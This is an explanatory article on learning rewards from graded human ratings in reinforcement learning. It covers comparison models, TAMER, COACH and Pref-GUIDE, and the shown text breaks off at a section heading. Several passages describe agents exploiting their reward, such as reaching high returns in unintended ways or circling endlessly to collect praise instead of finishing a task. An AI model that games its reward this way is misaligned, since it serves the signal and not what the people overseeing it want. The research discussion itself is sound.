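# Learning from graded human ratings of behaviour in sequential decision-making

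## What a graded rating tells a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Normally a designer writes a rule that gives each of the agent's actions a numerical reward, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In learning from graded ratings, a person instead watches pieces of the agent's behaviour and rates each on a short ordered scale, such as bad, acceptable or good. An algorithm then infers from the ratings what the person wants, so the designer doesn't have to write the rule.

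Statisticians call such grades ordinal because they have an order but no fixed distance between steps. "Good" is better than "acceptable", but the grades don't show by how much. A learning algorithm needs these distances because it adds and averages rewards. The methods in this field differ mostly in the assumptions they make to get them.

### A decision problem with the reward missing

For a robot that delivers parcels inside a hospital, the *state* is everything that matters for the next decision, including the robot's position, its speed and who is standing in the corridor. An *action* is a decision such as turning, braking or waiting for the lift. The robot's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. One ride from the loading bay to a ward is a *trajectory*, the sequence $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots$, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory,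 often a clip of a second or two.

Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process. In the standard form, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, set out, it consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from one state to the next, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

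$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average return.

For the hospital robot, the difficulty is choosing the reward $r$. A reward for speed produces a robot that brushes past patients, and a heavy penalty for coming close to people may produce one that waits in an alcove all day. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from human judgements, describe the general pattern, in which agents earn high returns in ways the designer neither expected nor intended. Preferences also differ from one workplace or household to another. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot that must learn where its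 new owners want things put away, and note that writing a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the task.

The nurses, however, can recognise a good ride, so the designer drops $r$ and asks them instead. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the resulting problem as a decision process without reward, plus a number of grades $n$. In the hospital $n = 3$, and after each ride a nurse presses 0 for bad, 1 for acceptable or 2 for good. The data are a list of pairs $(\sigma_i, c_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ is a piece of behaviour and $c_i$ is its grade. Most methods fit a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$, usually a neural network, to this list and train the policy on $\hat r$ as if it were the real reward. A few skip the reward model and use the grades to train the policy directly.

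### Grades beside other kinds of feedback

| Signal | What the person does | What the agent still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | Scores each action | Nothing, if the scores are right |
| Binary label | Marks a ride good or bad | Differences among the good rides and among the bad ones |
| Graded rating | Gives a ride 0, 1 or 2 | Differences within a grade, and the distance between grades |
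| Comparison | Picks the better of two rides | Whether either ride was any good |
| Demonstration | Steers the robot through a ride | How bad the alternatives are |

A score for every step would show how good each decision was, but a robot that decides ten times a second makes 3,000 decisions on a five-minute ride, and no nurse will score them all. Some systems do collect live feedback on single actions. Demonstrations also carry a lot of information. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and ask which reward functions remain possible once the person has chosen. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this choice cuts the space of possible rewards in half. A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown,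 so it rules out more rewards. But it takes skill, since the nurse would have to steer the robot well. Zhang and colleagues note that a sports coach can give useful feedback to athletes whose performance the coach could not match.

Jeon and colleagues fit praise and punishment into the same scheme by interpreting them as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. An absolute judgement is then an implicit comparison with the rater's expectations, which can change over time. A nurse who has watched the robot improve for a month may give a 1 to a ride that would have earned a 2 in the first week, and an algorithm that pools the two grades will treat the gap between them as a real difference in quality.

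### What fits into one grade

A grade on an $n$-point scale carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, as does any choice among $n$ alternatives. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same bound to picking one of eight training runs, which conveys at most three bits. The limit for the nurse's three buttons is 1.58 bits, which she reaches only by using all three equally often. If 90% of rides are acceptable and 5% fall at each end of the scale, a grade carries 0.57 bits on average, so a three-point scale can deliver less information than a yes-or-no label, which can carry up to one bit.

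White and colleagues object that each comparison yields a single bit. That is true of a strict choice between two rides, but a rater who may also answer "equally good" has three possible answers, which can again carry up to 1.58 bits. The better argument for grades is that they convey how good each ride was, as well as which was better. Suppose the robot knocks over a drip stand on one ride and blocks a lift for ten minutes on another. A comparison still picks one of them as better. White and colleagues describe the missing answer as "A is better than B, but they're both bad!", and a pair of zeros conveys the second half of it. Without that information, an agent can keep improving according to the comparisons and have no sign of how far it still is from what the person wants. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) make the same point statistically in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. Ratings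 contain information about the average quality of the items, but comparisons contain none, because raising every item's quality by the same amount leaves all comparisons unchanged.

Grades also rank some rides against each other. If the nurse grades 30 rides and uses each button ten times, the rides form 435 pairs, and the grades differ in 300 of them. She has ordered those 300 pairs without comparing any two rides directly. The agent learns nothing about which ride was better in the remaining 135 pairs.

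*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) works out how many ratings it takes to order such pairs in a simple case. Each item has a hidden score, and each rater has a private threshold and gives a 1 to everything above it and a 0 to the rest. All raters agree on the true order and make no errors. Two items in the same bin stay unordered until a rater arrives whose threshold falls between them. Ranking $m$ items almost perfectly takes a number of ratings that grows at least as fast as $m^2$, whereas the number of comparisons needed grows as $m \log m$. For 100 items that is 10,000 ratings against about 660 comparisons, constant factors aside. A single nurse with fixed standards would never separate two rides in the same bin, however often she graded them. The result overstates the practical difficulty in one respect, because the items in this setting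 have nothing in common, while a reward model applies what it has learned about one ride to similar rides. But it correctly shows that grades, though useful for sorting the rough from the decent, are weak among behaviours already close in quality, where comparisons are most useful.

Using several raters creates the opposite problem. Their different thresholds help to distinguish behaviours that a single rater would grade the same, but, as Goldberger and Rudi note, the same thumbs-up can mean different things from different people. If an algorithm does not model this, its averages will reflect the raters' standards as well as the quality of the behaviour.

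### From one grade to many steps

A nurse gives a ride a 0 because the robot clipped a bed during perhaps 20 of its 3,000 steps. To improve the policy, the learning algorithm has to identify those steps. The grade can be given as a reward at the end of the ride, but learning is then slow because, as *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes, a late reward is a weak and noisy signal for early decisions.

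Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study a simplified version of the problem. Their agent sees one score per trajectory, equal to the sum of the hidden step rewards, and estimates those rewards by least squares. One ride gives a single equation with up to 3,000 unknowns, which can't be solved on its own, but rides overlap. If two rides share the corridor and the lift, and only the low-scoring one squeezed past a bed, the difference in score must come from squeezing past the bed. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the same idea for neural networks, which is to fit step rewards whose sum matches the episode's score and then train the policy on those rewards.

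All of this assumes that the person's judgement is a sum over steps and that the same action in the same state always adds the same amount. People may not grade that way. The nurse may judge a ride bad after one collision and no worse after a second, whereas a sum would lower the rating again. Researchers also disagree on how a rater weighs the steps of a segment. White and colleagues discount later steps, so the beginning counts most. Lee and colleagues discount earlier steps when they imitate a short-sighted rater. With their factor of 0.9, the first step of a 50-step segment has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

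### From an order to numbers

Suppose policy A produces only acceptable rides, and policy B produces good and bad rides in equal shares. The hospital's choice between them matters because the machine moves among patients. If bad, acceptable and good rides score 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1. If only the score for a good ride changes, to 10, A still averages 1 but B averages 5. If only the score for a bad ride changes, to −10, A still averages 1 but B averages −4. All three scales preserve the order of the nurse's grades, so her grades alone don't determine which policy is better.

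The simplest approach is to treat the grade as a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) does this with ratings from 1 to 10, fitting a reward model to minimise the mean squared error between the rating and the sum of predicted rewards over a segment. This makes the step from 1 to 2 the same size as the step from 9 to 10. At the other extreme, some methods use only the order of the grades. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) notes that without a metric one cannot simply add ordinal rewards and needs another measure of a policy's quality. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes such a measure for common learning algorithms. Ordinal regression, an old statistical method, falls between these approaches. It assumes a hidden continuous score and estimates from the data the thresholds between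 grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies it to graded judgements of language models' answers.

### The benchmark: learning from comparisons

Since 2017, most work has used comparisons rather than grades, following *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. In that paper, people compared two clips of one to two seconds and said which they preferred. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The agent acted and learned from the current reward model while a person compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model learned from the comparisons.

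The link between the reward model and the person's answer is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ for the predicted returns of the two clips, which Christiano and colleagues summed without any discount. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

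The expression on the right is the *logistic function* of the difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The middle expression is the two-option case of the *softmax*, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising $e$ to each number and dividing each result by their sum. If the model predicts returns of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$.

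Training then minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which in its simplest form is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so the answers the model considered least likely change it most. A related quantity is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from a reference $q$ and is zero only when they are equal. If the robot used to turn left or right at a junction with equal probability and now turns left 90% of the time, the new policy's divergence from the old one is 0.37. Methods that adjust a working policy use this divergence as a penalty to keep the new policy close to the old one.

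Returns of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, because the formula depends only on the difference between returns. Comparisons therefore don't fix the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues had to normalise the model's output before training on it. The formula does give distances, but it relies on an assumption about human error. If a person prefers one clip to another 73 times in 100, the clips' returns are assumed to differ by one unit. If the person always chose the same clip, the fitted gap would grow without limit unless something constrained it. Comparison methods therefore face a version of the problem that grades pose, and they solve it by inferring distances from how inconsistently people choose.

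The method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. It used 900 comparisons and took less than an hour to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game.

Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons over scores mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially in the robotics tasks. They report this from experience, without a measurement. They also ran an ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, in which scores replaced comparisons. Comparisons did much better in robotics, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were hard to fit, and in Atari neither was consistently ahead. But the scores in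 this test came from a program, which supplied the exact, unrounded total reward of each clip. The ablation therefore tests whether a network fits totals or comparisons more easily, and it provides hardly any evidence on whether a person should press one of three buttons. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) cites the psychometric literature for the view that people struggle with numerical scores but give ordinal feedback reliably, and a coarse grade is ordinal feedback.

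Later evidence has weakened the case against ratings, though ratings have not replaced comparisons. In the user study by White and colleagues, people gave ratings faster than comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained agents on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments and found that other kinds matched or surpassed comparisons. Work on language models still builds on the Bradley-Terry formula, according to *Beyond Binary Preferences*, and much of the effort has gone into extending it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists versions for answers such as "slightly better" and for rankings of several candidates.

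### Simulated raters

Much of the evidence on grades comes from *simulated raters*, programs that use a task's built-in reward to produce grades or comparisons instead of a person. They are inexpensive and repeatable, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well the trained agent does. However, they can only be used on tasks that already have a reward.

Testing a method with a perfect simulated rater makes it look better than it is. Lee and colleagues therefore built simulated raters that compare clips but err one time in ten, choose partly at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, call close pairs equal, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything worthwhile. Two leading algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often poorly when some were wrong. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from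 half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

Researchers usually simulate a grade by computing a segment's true return and checking which of $n$ intervals it falls into. White and colleagues and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues both make the intervals equally wide. This puts the simulated "good" exactly as far above "acceptable" as "acceptable" is above "bad", whereas human grades don't specify these distances. The simulated grades will therefore confirm the assumption of any method that treats the distances as equal.

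## Scores given while the agent acts: TAMER, COACH and Pref-GUIDE

A person can also score an agent while it acts. In the hospital, a nurse would walk beside the robot with a keypad, pressing plus when it gives way to a patient and minus when it cuts a corner. Each press concerns a moment that has just passed, so the algorithm no longer has to find the 20 bad steps in a ride of 3,000. But the nurse needs time to react, and her standards may shift during the session. TAMER learns to predict such scores, COACH uses them to correct the robot's current behaviour, and Pref-GUIDE compares scores given within a few seconds of each other and keeps only which are higher.

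### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

Earlier systems had fed a trainer's presses to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as if they were reward. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed to predict them instead. TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the signal $h$ the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum $w \cdot f(s,a)$ of features, which for the hospital robot might include its speed and its distance from the nearest person. After each signal the weights change by

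$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w \cdot f(s,a)\big)\, f(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the nurse gives +1 and the model predicted 0.4, the error is 0.6, and the prediction rises for this action and for others with similar features. This is ordinary regression on the scores. TAMER makes no update when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. Silence can mean other things too. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed what silence meant simply by changing the trainers' instructions.

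In the next version, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, allowed for reaction time. They treat the delay between an event and the press as random, with a probability density $p$. If step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

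The update then uses the weighted sum $\sum_i c_i f_i$ in place of the features of a single step. One of their tests was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum to climb out. Each step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and they assumed every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

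The agent picks the action with the highest prediction, $\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$, so its choice depends only on the order of the predictions within a state. With a perfect model, a trainer who scored a poor, a fair and a good action 1, 2 and 10 would produce the same behaviour as one who scored them 1, 2 and 3. The unknown distances between grades still affect TAMER, however, because its regression averages scores. When a trainer scores the same action differently on two occasions, or when two actions share features, the fitted value depends on how far apart the scores are.

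Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris using two keys, one for praise and one for criticism. By their third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average. A competing method that also learned a value for each move cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched over whole policies did nothing useful for at least the first hundred games but eventually did far better, with one reaching 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better than a standard algorithm for the first five episodes, after which the version of that algorithm tuned for longer training caught up. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. TAMER's advantage was its fast start, which matters most on a physical robot, where bad attempts are expensive. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with Deep TAMER,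 a 2018 successor, learned the Atari game Bowling from the screen image and ended up playing better than their trainers.

### What greedy choice leaves out

Choosing the action with the highest predicted score amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the trainer has already taken later consequences into account. A nurse who sees the robot turn into an empty corridor gives a plus because the rest of the ride should go well, so the algorithm does not need to add up future scores.

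TAMER can learn a poor policy when the trainer scores only what has just happened. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two routes. Going right earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Going left earns 4 and then 10, which is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so left is better when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.6. TAMER learns to go left if the trainer thinks ahead and scores the left turn higher. But if the trainer scores each move by its immediate result, giving 4 to the left turn and 10 to the right, TAMER goes right whatever the value of $\gamma$.

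Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that the obvious remedy, treating the predicted scores as rewards and maximising their long-run sum, fails because trainers give more praise than criticism. Suppose the hospital robot is two good moves from the ward, and each good move earns +1 and each bad move −1. Finishing the delivery is worth about 2. Driving in a circle of three good moves and one bad one earns 2 on every lap, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ circling forever is worth about 50, so the robot learns to keep circling and never arrives. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits". Earlier projects had discounted the future unusually heavily, with factors as low as 0.7, where 0.9 or more is normal for programmed rewards. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern and explain it.

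Greedy choice avoids the loops by ignoring the future. Knox and Stone found that simple tasks can also avoid them by continuing after the goal, as when the robot goes straight on to its next delivery. Reaching the goal then no longer ends the praise. With this change, agents learned successfully from the long-run sum of human scores, for the first time according to Knox and Stone. The trouble returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position, as it would have to in a large problem.

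### People grade the learner as well as the action

TAMER treats the trainer's scores as a function of the state and the action. Knox and Stone suspected that this function changes, because a trainer expects more as the agent improves, and they recommended learning algorithms that can follow a changing target. They had not tested this suspicion, but MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) did in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. In their experiment, the behaviour to be scored was always the same, and only what the agent had done before it differed.

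Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square, as fast as possible and without stepping on green squares. After every step they set a slider between −50 and 50, labelled with treats and praise at one end and scolding and a mild electric shock at the other. Training lasted three episodes. In the first two, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third, every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the scores the three groups gave for the first step of that episode.

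| Dog's behaviour in episodes 1 and 2 | Mean score for the same step in episode 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog has improved | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright, so nothing has changed | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so the dog has got worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a worse dog praised the same step that the others criticized. The improving group differed reliably from both other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Scores also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which described each dog as already bad, alright or good at the task. Either way, a model trained on the pooled scores would average the praise and criticism and rate the step as roughly neutral.

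### COACH: the score as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people score an action by how it compares with what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average return from state $s$ onwards when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the average return when it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

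$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

MacGlashan and colleagues use three actions to show how an advantage changes sign as the agent learns. Suppose the hospital robot meets a bed in the corridor and can push past it, wait, or slow down and go around, with long-run values of 0, 1 and 2. If the robot nearly always pushes past, $V \approx 0$ and waiting has an advantage of about +1. Once the robot has learned to go around, $V \approx 2$ and waiting has an advantage of about −1, although the value of waiting is still 1. The advantage of going around shrinks from 2 towards 0 as the robot adopts it. This matches the common observation that trainers give less and less feedback as an agent improves, which animal trainers do deliberately.

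The advantage only roughly matches the scores in the dog experiment. A dog that always takes the same step does as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet participants gave the unchanged dog −18. Under this formula, the dog that had got worse should have received the lowest score, but it did not. The experiment supports the general claim that scores depend on the agent's past behaviour much more strongly than it supports this formula.

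The formula is attractive because a learning rule follows directly from it. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy and $J$ for its average return. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ from every $Q^\pi(s,a)$ leaves the result unchanged. The advantage can therefore replace $Q$. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ turns the inner sum into an average over the actions that the agent actually takes, so that each step provides one sample of the gradient. The usual algorithms of this kind, called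 actor-critic algorithms, train a separate function, the critic, to estimate the advantage. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the person's score $f$ instead:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. If the policy is a softmax over one parameter per action, a score of +1 for an action the agent takes 20% of the time raises that action's parameter by $0.8\alpha$. The same score for an action the agent takes 95% of the time raises the parameter by only $0.05\alpha$.

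The proof that COACH reaches a local optimum requires the average score to equal the advantage, plus an offset that can vary by state but not by action. A nurse may therefore be generous in busy corridors and strict in empty ones, but within one state, the gap between her average scores for two actions must equal the gap between their advantages. This assumes that the distances between grades are meaningful. Reading the score as an advantage also means that zero marks an action as good as the agent's current behaviour on average, though the proof doesn't depend on this. The nurse can't see the policy's probabilities, so she has to estimate the robot's usual behaviour by watching it.

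### Tests in a grid and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates long-run returns. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of penalised cells. Programs supplied three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
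|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in a penalised cell | Learns | Can fail to learn | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback also reaches earlier steps |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct action | Poor: the agent avoids ending the episode | Slightly the best | Good |
| Advantage over the current policy | Slow; 14% of runs still do badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improve in 100 episodes | Best |

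Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The table therefore shows how much a wrong guess about the meaning of a score can hurt performance, but not which algorithm suits people. Q-learning's failure with correct-action feedback is another example of a positive circuit.

The robot tests used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. A trainer pressed buttons on a game controller worth −1, +1 or +4. This is a three-grade scale on which the designers fixed the distances themselves, and they also gave the top grade a different reach into the past. COACH keeps a running total of recent gradients, called an eligibility trace, which shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at every step:

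$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The robot added each gradient to the trace six steps late, to allow about 0.2 seconds for the trainer to react. For the ±1 buttons, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so a decision one second older than the newest one counted about a fifth as much. For the +4 button, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so pressing it credited nearly everything the robot had done recently. A decision a minute older than the newest one still counted 83% as much.

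With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple: following a pink ball, approaching it when far away and backing off when near, and hiding from it. The other two required combining earlier lessons. To make the robot drive back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach and then turn away from each object separately. To teach it to go to the cylinder, the trainer lured it there with the ball and then pressed +4. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at both combined ones.

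One reason was that praise could make TAMER drop a behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid presses, which added up to a large score, to train it to stay still near the ball and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view it correctly stayed, but when they praised it once for staying, it drove forward. Suppose the model predicted 6 for staying and 5 for driving. A score of 1 for staying makes the regression lower that prediction, perhaps to 3.5, so driving now has the higher prediction and the agent chooses it. This can't happen with COACH, because any positive score strengthens the action. The comparison is otherwise weak evidence about ordinary users. The trainer was a co-author who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the strategies it was built for, and the results describe behaviour without giving success rates.

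Shah and colleagues later found that the original COACH algorithm wrongly gives late and early updates in an episode the same weight, as if $\gamma$ were 1. In the example with two routes and $\gamma = 0.5$, going right is worth 10 and going left only 9, but an agent trained with COACH goes left because that route is worth 14 without discounting. Their E-COACH multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts the steps since the episode began. They prove that it converges, at least to a local optimum or a saddle point, whether the trainer gives immediate rewards, marks each action right or wrong, or gives advantages. But the proof for right-or-wrong marks assumes a task that never ends, so it doesn't cover the setting in which positive circuits arise. Shah and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence that people seldom give immediate rewards, which makes the correction matter less for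 human trainers than for the theory.

### Do people repeat their own scores?

Under COACH, a score can change because the agent has changed. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested whether scores also change when the agent stays the same. Ninety crowdworkers watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one action by a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half of the crowdworkers rated each action "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The participants were not told that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order. Three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

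| Scale | What counts as agreement | Clips on which people agreed with themselves | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that fine scores are less consistent than binary ones only when scores must match exactly. A tolerance of two points either way is generous on an 11-point scale, but the last column, calculated as if people chose every answer equally often, suggests that the wide tolerance alone doesn't explain the result. The scores contain information, but they aren't precise to a single point, so a method that treats a 6 and a 7 as different amounts of reward is mostly fitting noise. This is an argument for short scales like the nurse's three buttons, although Yu and colleagues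 did not test one.

The scores also drifted. For 74 of the 90 participants, the average changed between the two halves by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-10 scale or more than 0.05 on the binary scale. It rose for 48 of them. The robot had not improved, so COACH's explanation doesn't apply, and rising standards would have lowered the averages. After correction for multiple tests, the two halves differed significantly for 27 of the 45 people using the 0-to-10 scale and 15 of the 45 using the binary one. Sessions took about 30 minutes with either scale. Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of feedback tracked the quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate, including the advantage.

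They then trained TAMER agents on each person's feedback and ran them on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on raw 0-to-10 scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores became negative, averaged 0.9 points lower than agents trained on binary answers. Splitting the scores at the midpoint did about as badly. The agents improved once Yu and colleagues passed the scores through a filter called STEADY, which sorts a person's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group, putting each new score in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. It then weights each score by where it falls in the distribution of that person's other scores. The distances between grades therefore depend on how often the person uses them, rather than on the numbers printed on the scale. With the filter, agents averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on binary answers.

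Another approach is to help people score consistently in the first place. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people score whole trajectories while looking at four they scored earlier. Two have predicted returns close to that of the new trajectory, and two follow a similar path through space. People can change the old scores or skip the new trajectory. In a simulated button-pressing task, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. But showing old examples slows scoring, so this method suits whole trajectories better than live behaviour.

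### Pref-GUIDE: comparisons within five seconds

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, accept that live scores drift and use them only over intervals too short for them to drift much. Their data come from GUIDE, a 2024 method with two phases. For the first five or ten minutes, a person watches the agent learn and gives it a continuous score between −1 and 1, which GUIDE adds to the game's own infrequent rewards. The person then leaves, and a neural network trained by regression to predict the scores supplies them for the rest of training. Fifty people had scored agents in three games played from images: Bowling, a treasure hunt (Find Treasure), and one-on-one Hide and Seek. Ji and Chen kept the first phase and replaced the regression.

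Ji and Chen first checked whether similar behaviour had received similar scores. Each score applies to a clip of three consecutive images and the actions taken. They converted the clips into lists of numbers with a pretrained image network and plotted them so that similar clips appeared close together. High and low scores were mixed together, though this was less obvious in Bowling. For one evaluator, they also picked eight clips from each game and found the closest match to each that was at least 100 time steps away. The paired clips looked very similar or nearly identical but had very different scores. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and later expecting the agent to head for the goal.

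The evidence is visual, with no measured rate of disagreement, so it is less precise than the evidence from Yu and colleagues' repeated clips. The evaluators may also have been reasonable, because a clip of three images leaves out what happened before. Entering a corner of the map is sensible the first time and wasteful the third time, so an evaluator has good reason to score the two visits differently. The regression has the same difficulty whether or not the evaluators are being reasonable, because the network is trained on two nearly equal inputs with very different targets and learns something in between.

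Pref-GUIDE turns the scores into comparisons. It slides a window over 10 consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and compares every clip in the window with every other, giving 45 pairs. For clips $A$ and $B$ with scores $f_A$ and $f_B$, the label is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_A - f_B \ge \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } f_B - f_A \ge \delta \\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margin $\delta$ is 5% of the range of the scale, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. If three clips in a window score 0.62, 0.58 and 0.10, the first two count as equal and both beat the third. A reward model then learns from the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used, by minimising

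$$-\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

A label of 0.5 trains the model to predict similar returns for the two clips. At two scores a second, a ten-minute session yields 1,200 scores but more than 10,000 distinct pairs. The pairs give the model many more constraints than the regression had, although they are not independent judgements, since each score appears in up to 18 of them.

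Converting scores to comparisons discards the size of the differences between them. Differences of 0.52 and 0.15 produce the same label, so the model can infer the size of a difference only from how consistently one kind of clip beats another. The conversion also discards the overall level of the scores. If an evaluator gives ten clips in a row scores near −0.9, the labels show that the clips were roughly equal but not that they were all bad. The model can learn that this stretch was worse than another only through clips that resemble those in both stretches and were compared with clips from each. Pref-GUIDE thus gives up the main advantage of grades over comparisons in return for protection against drift.

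### Combining fifty evaluators

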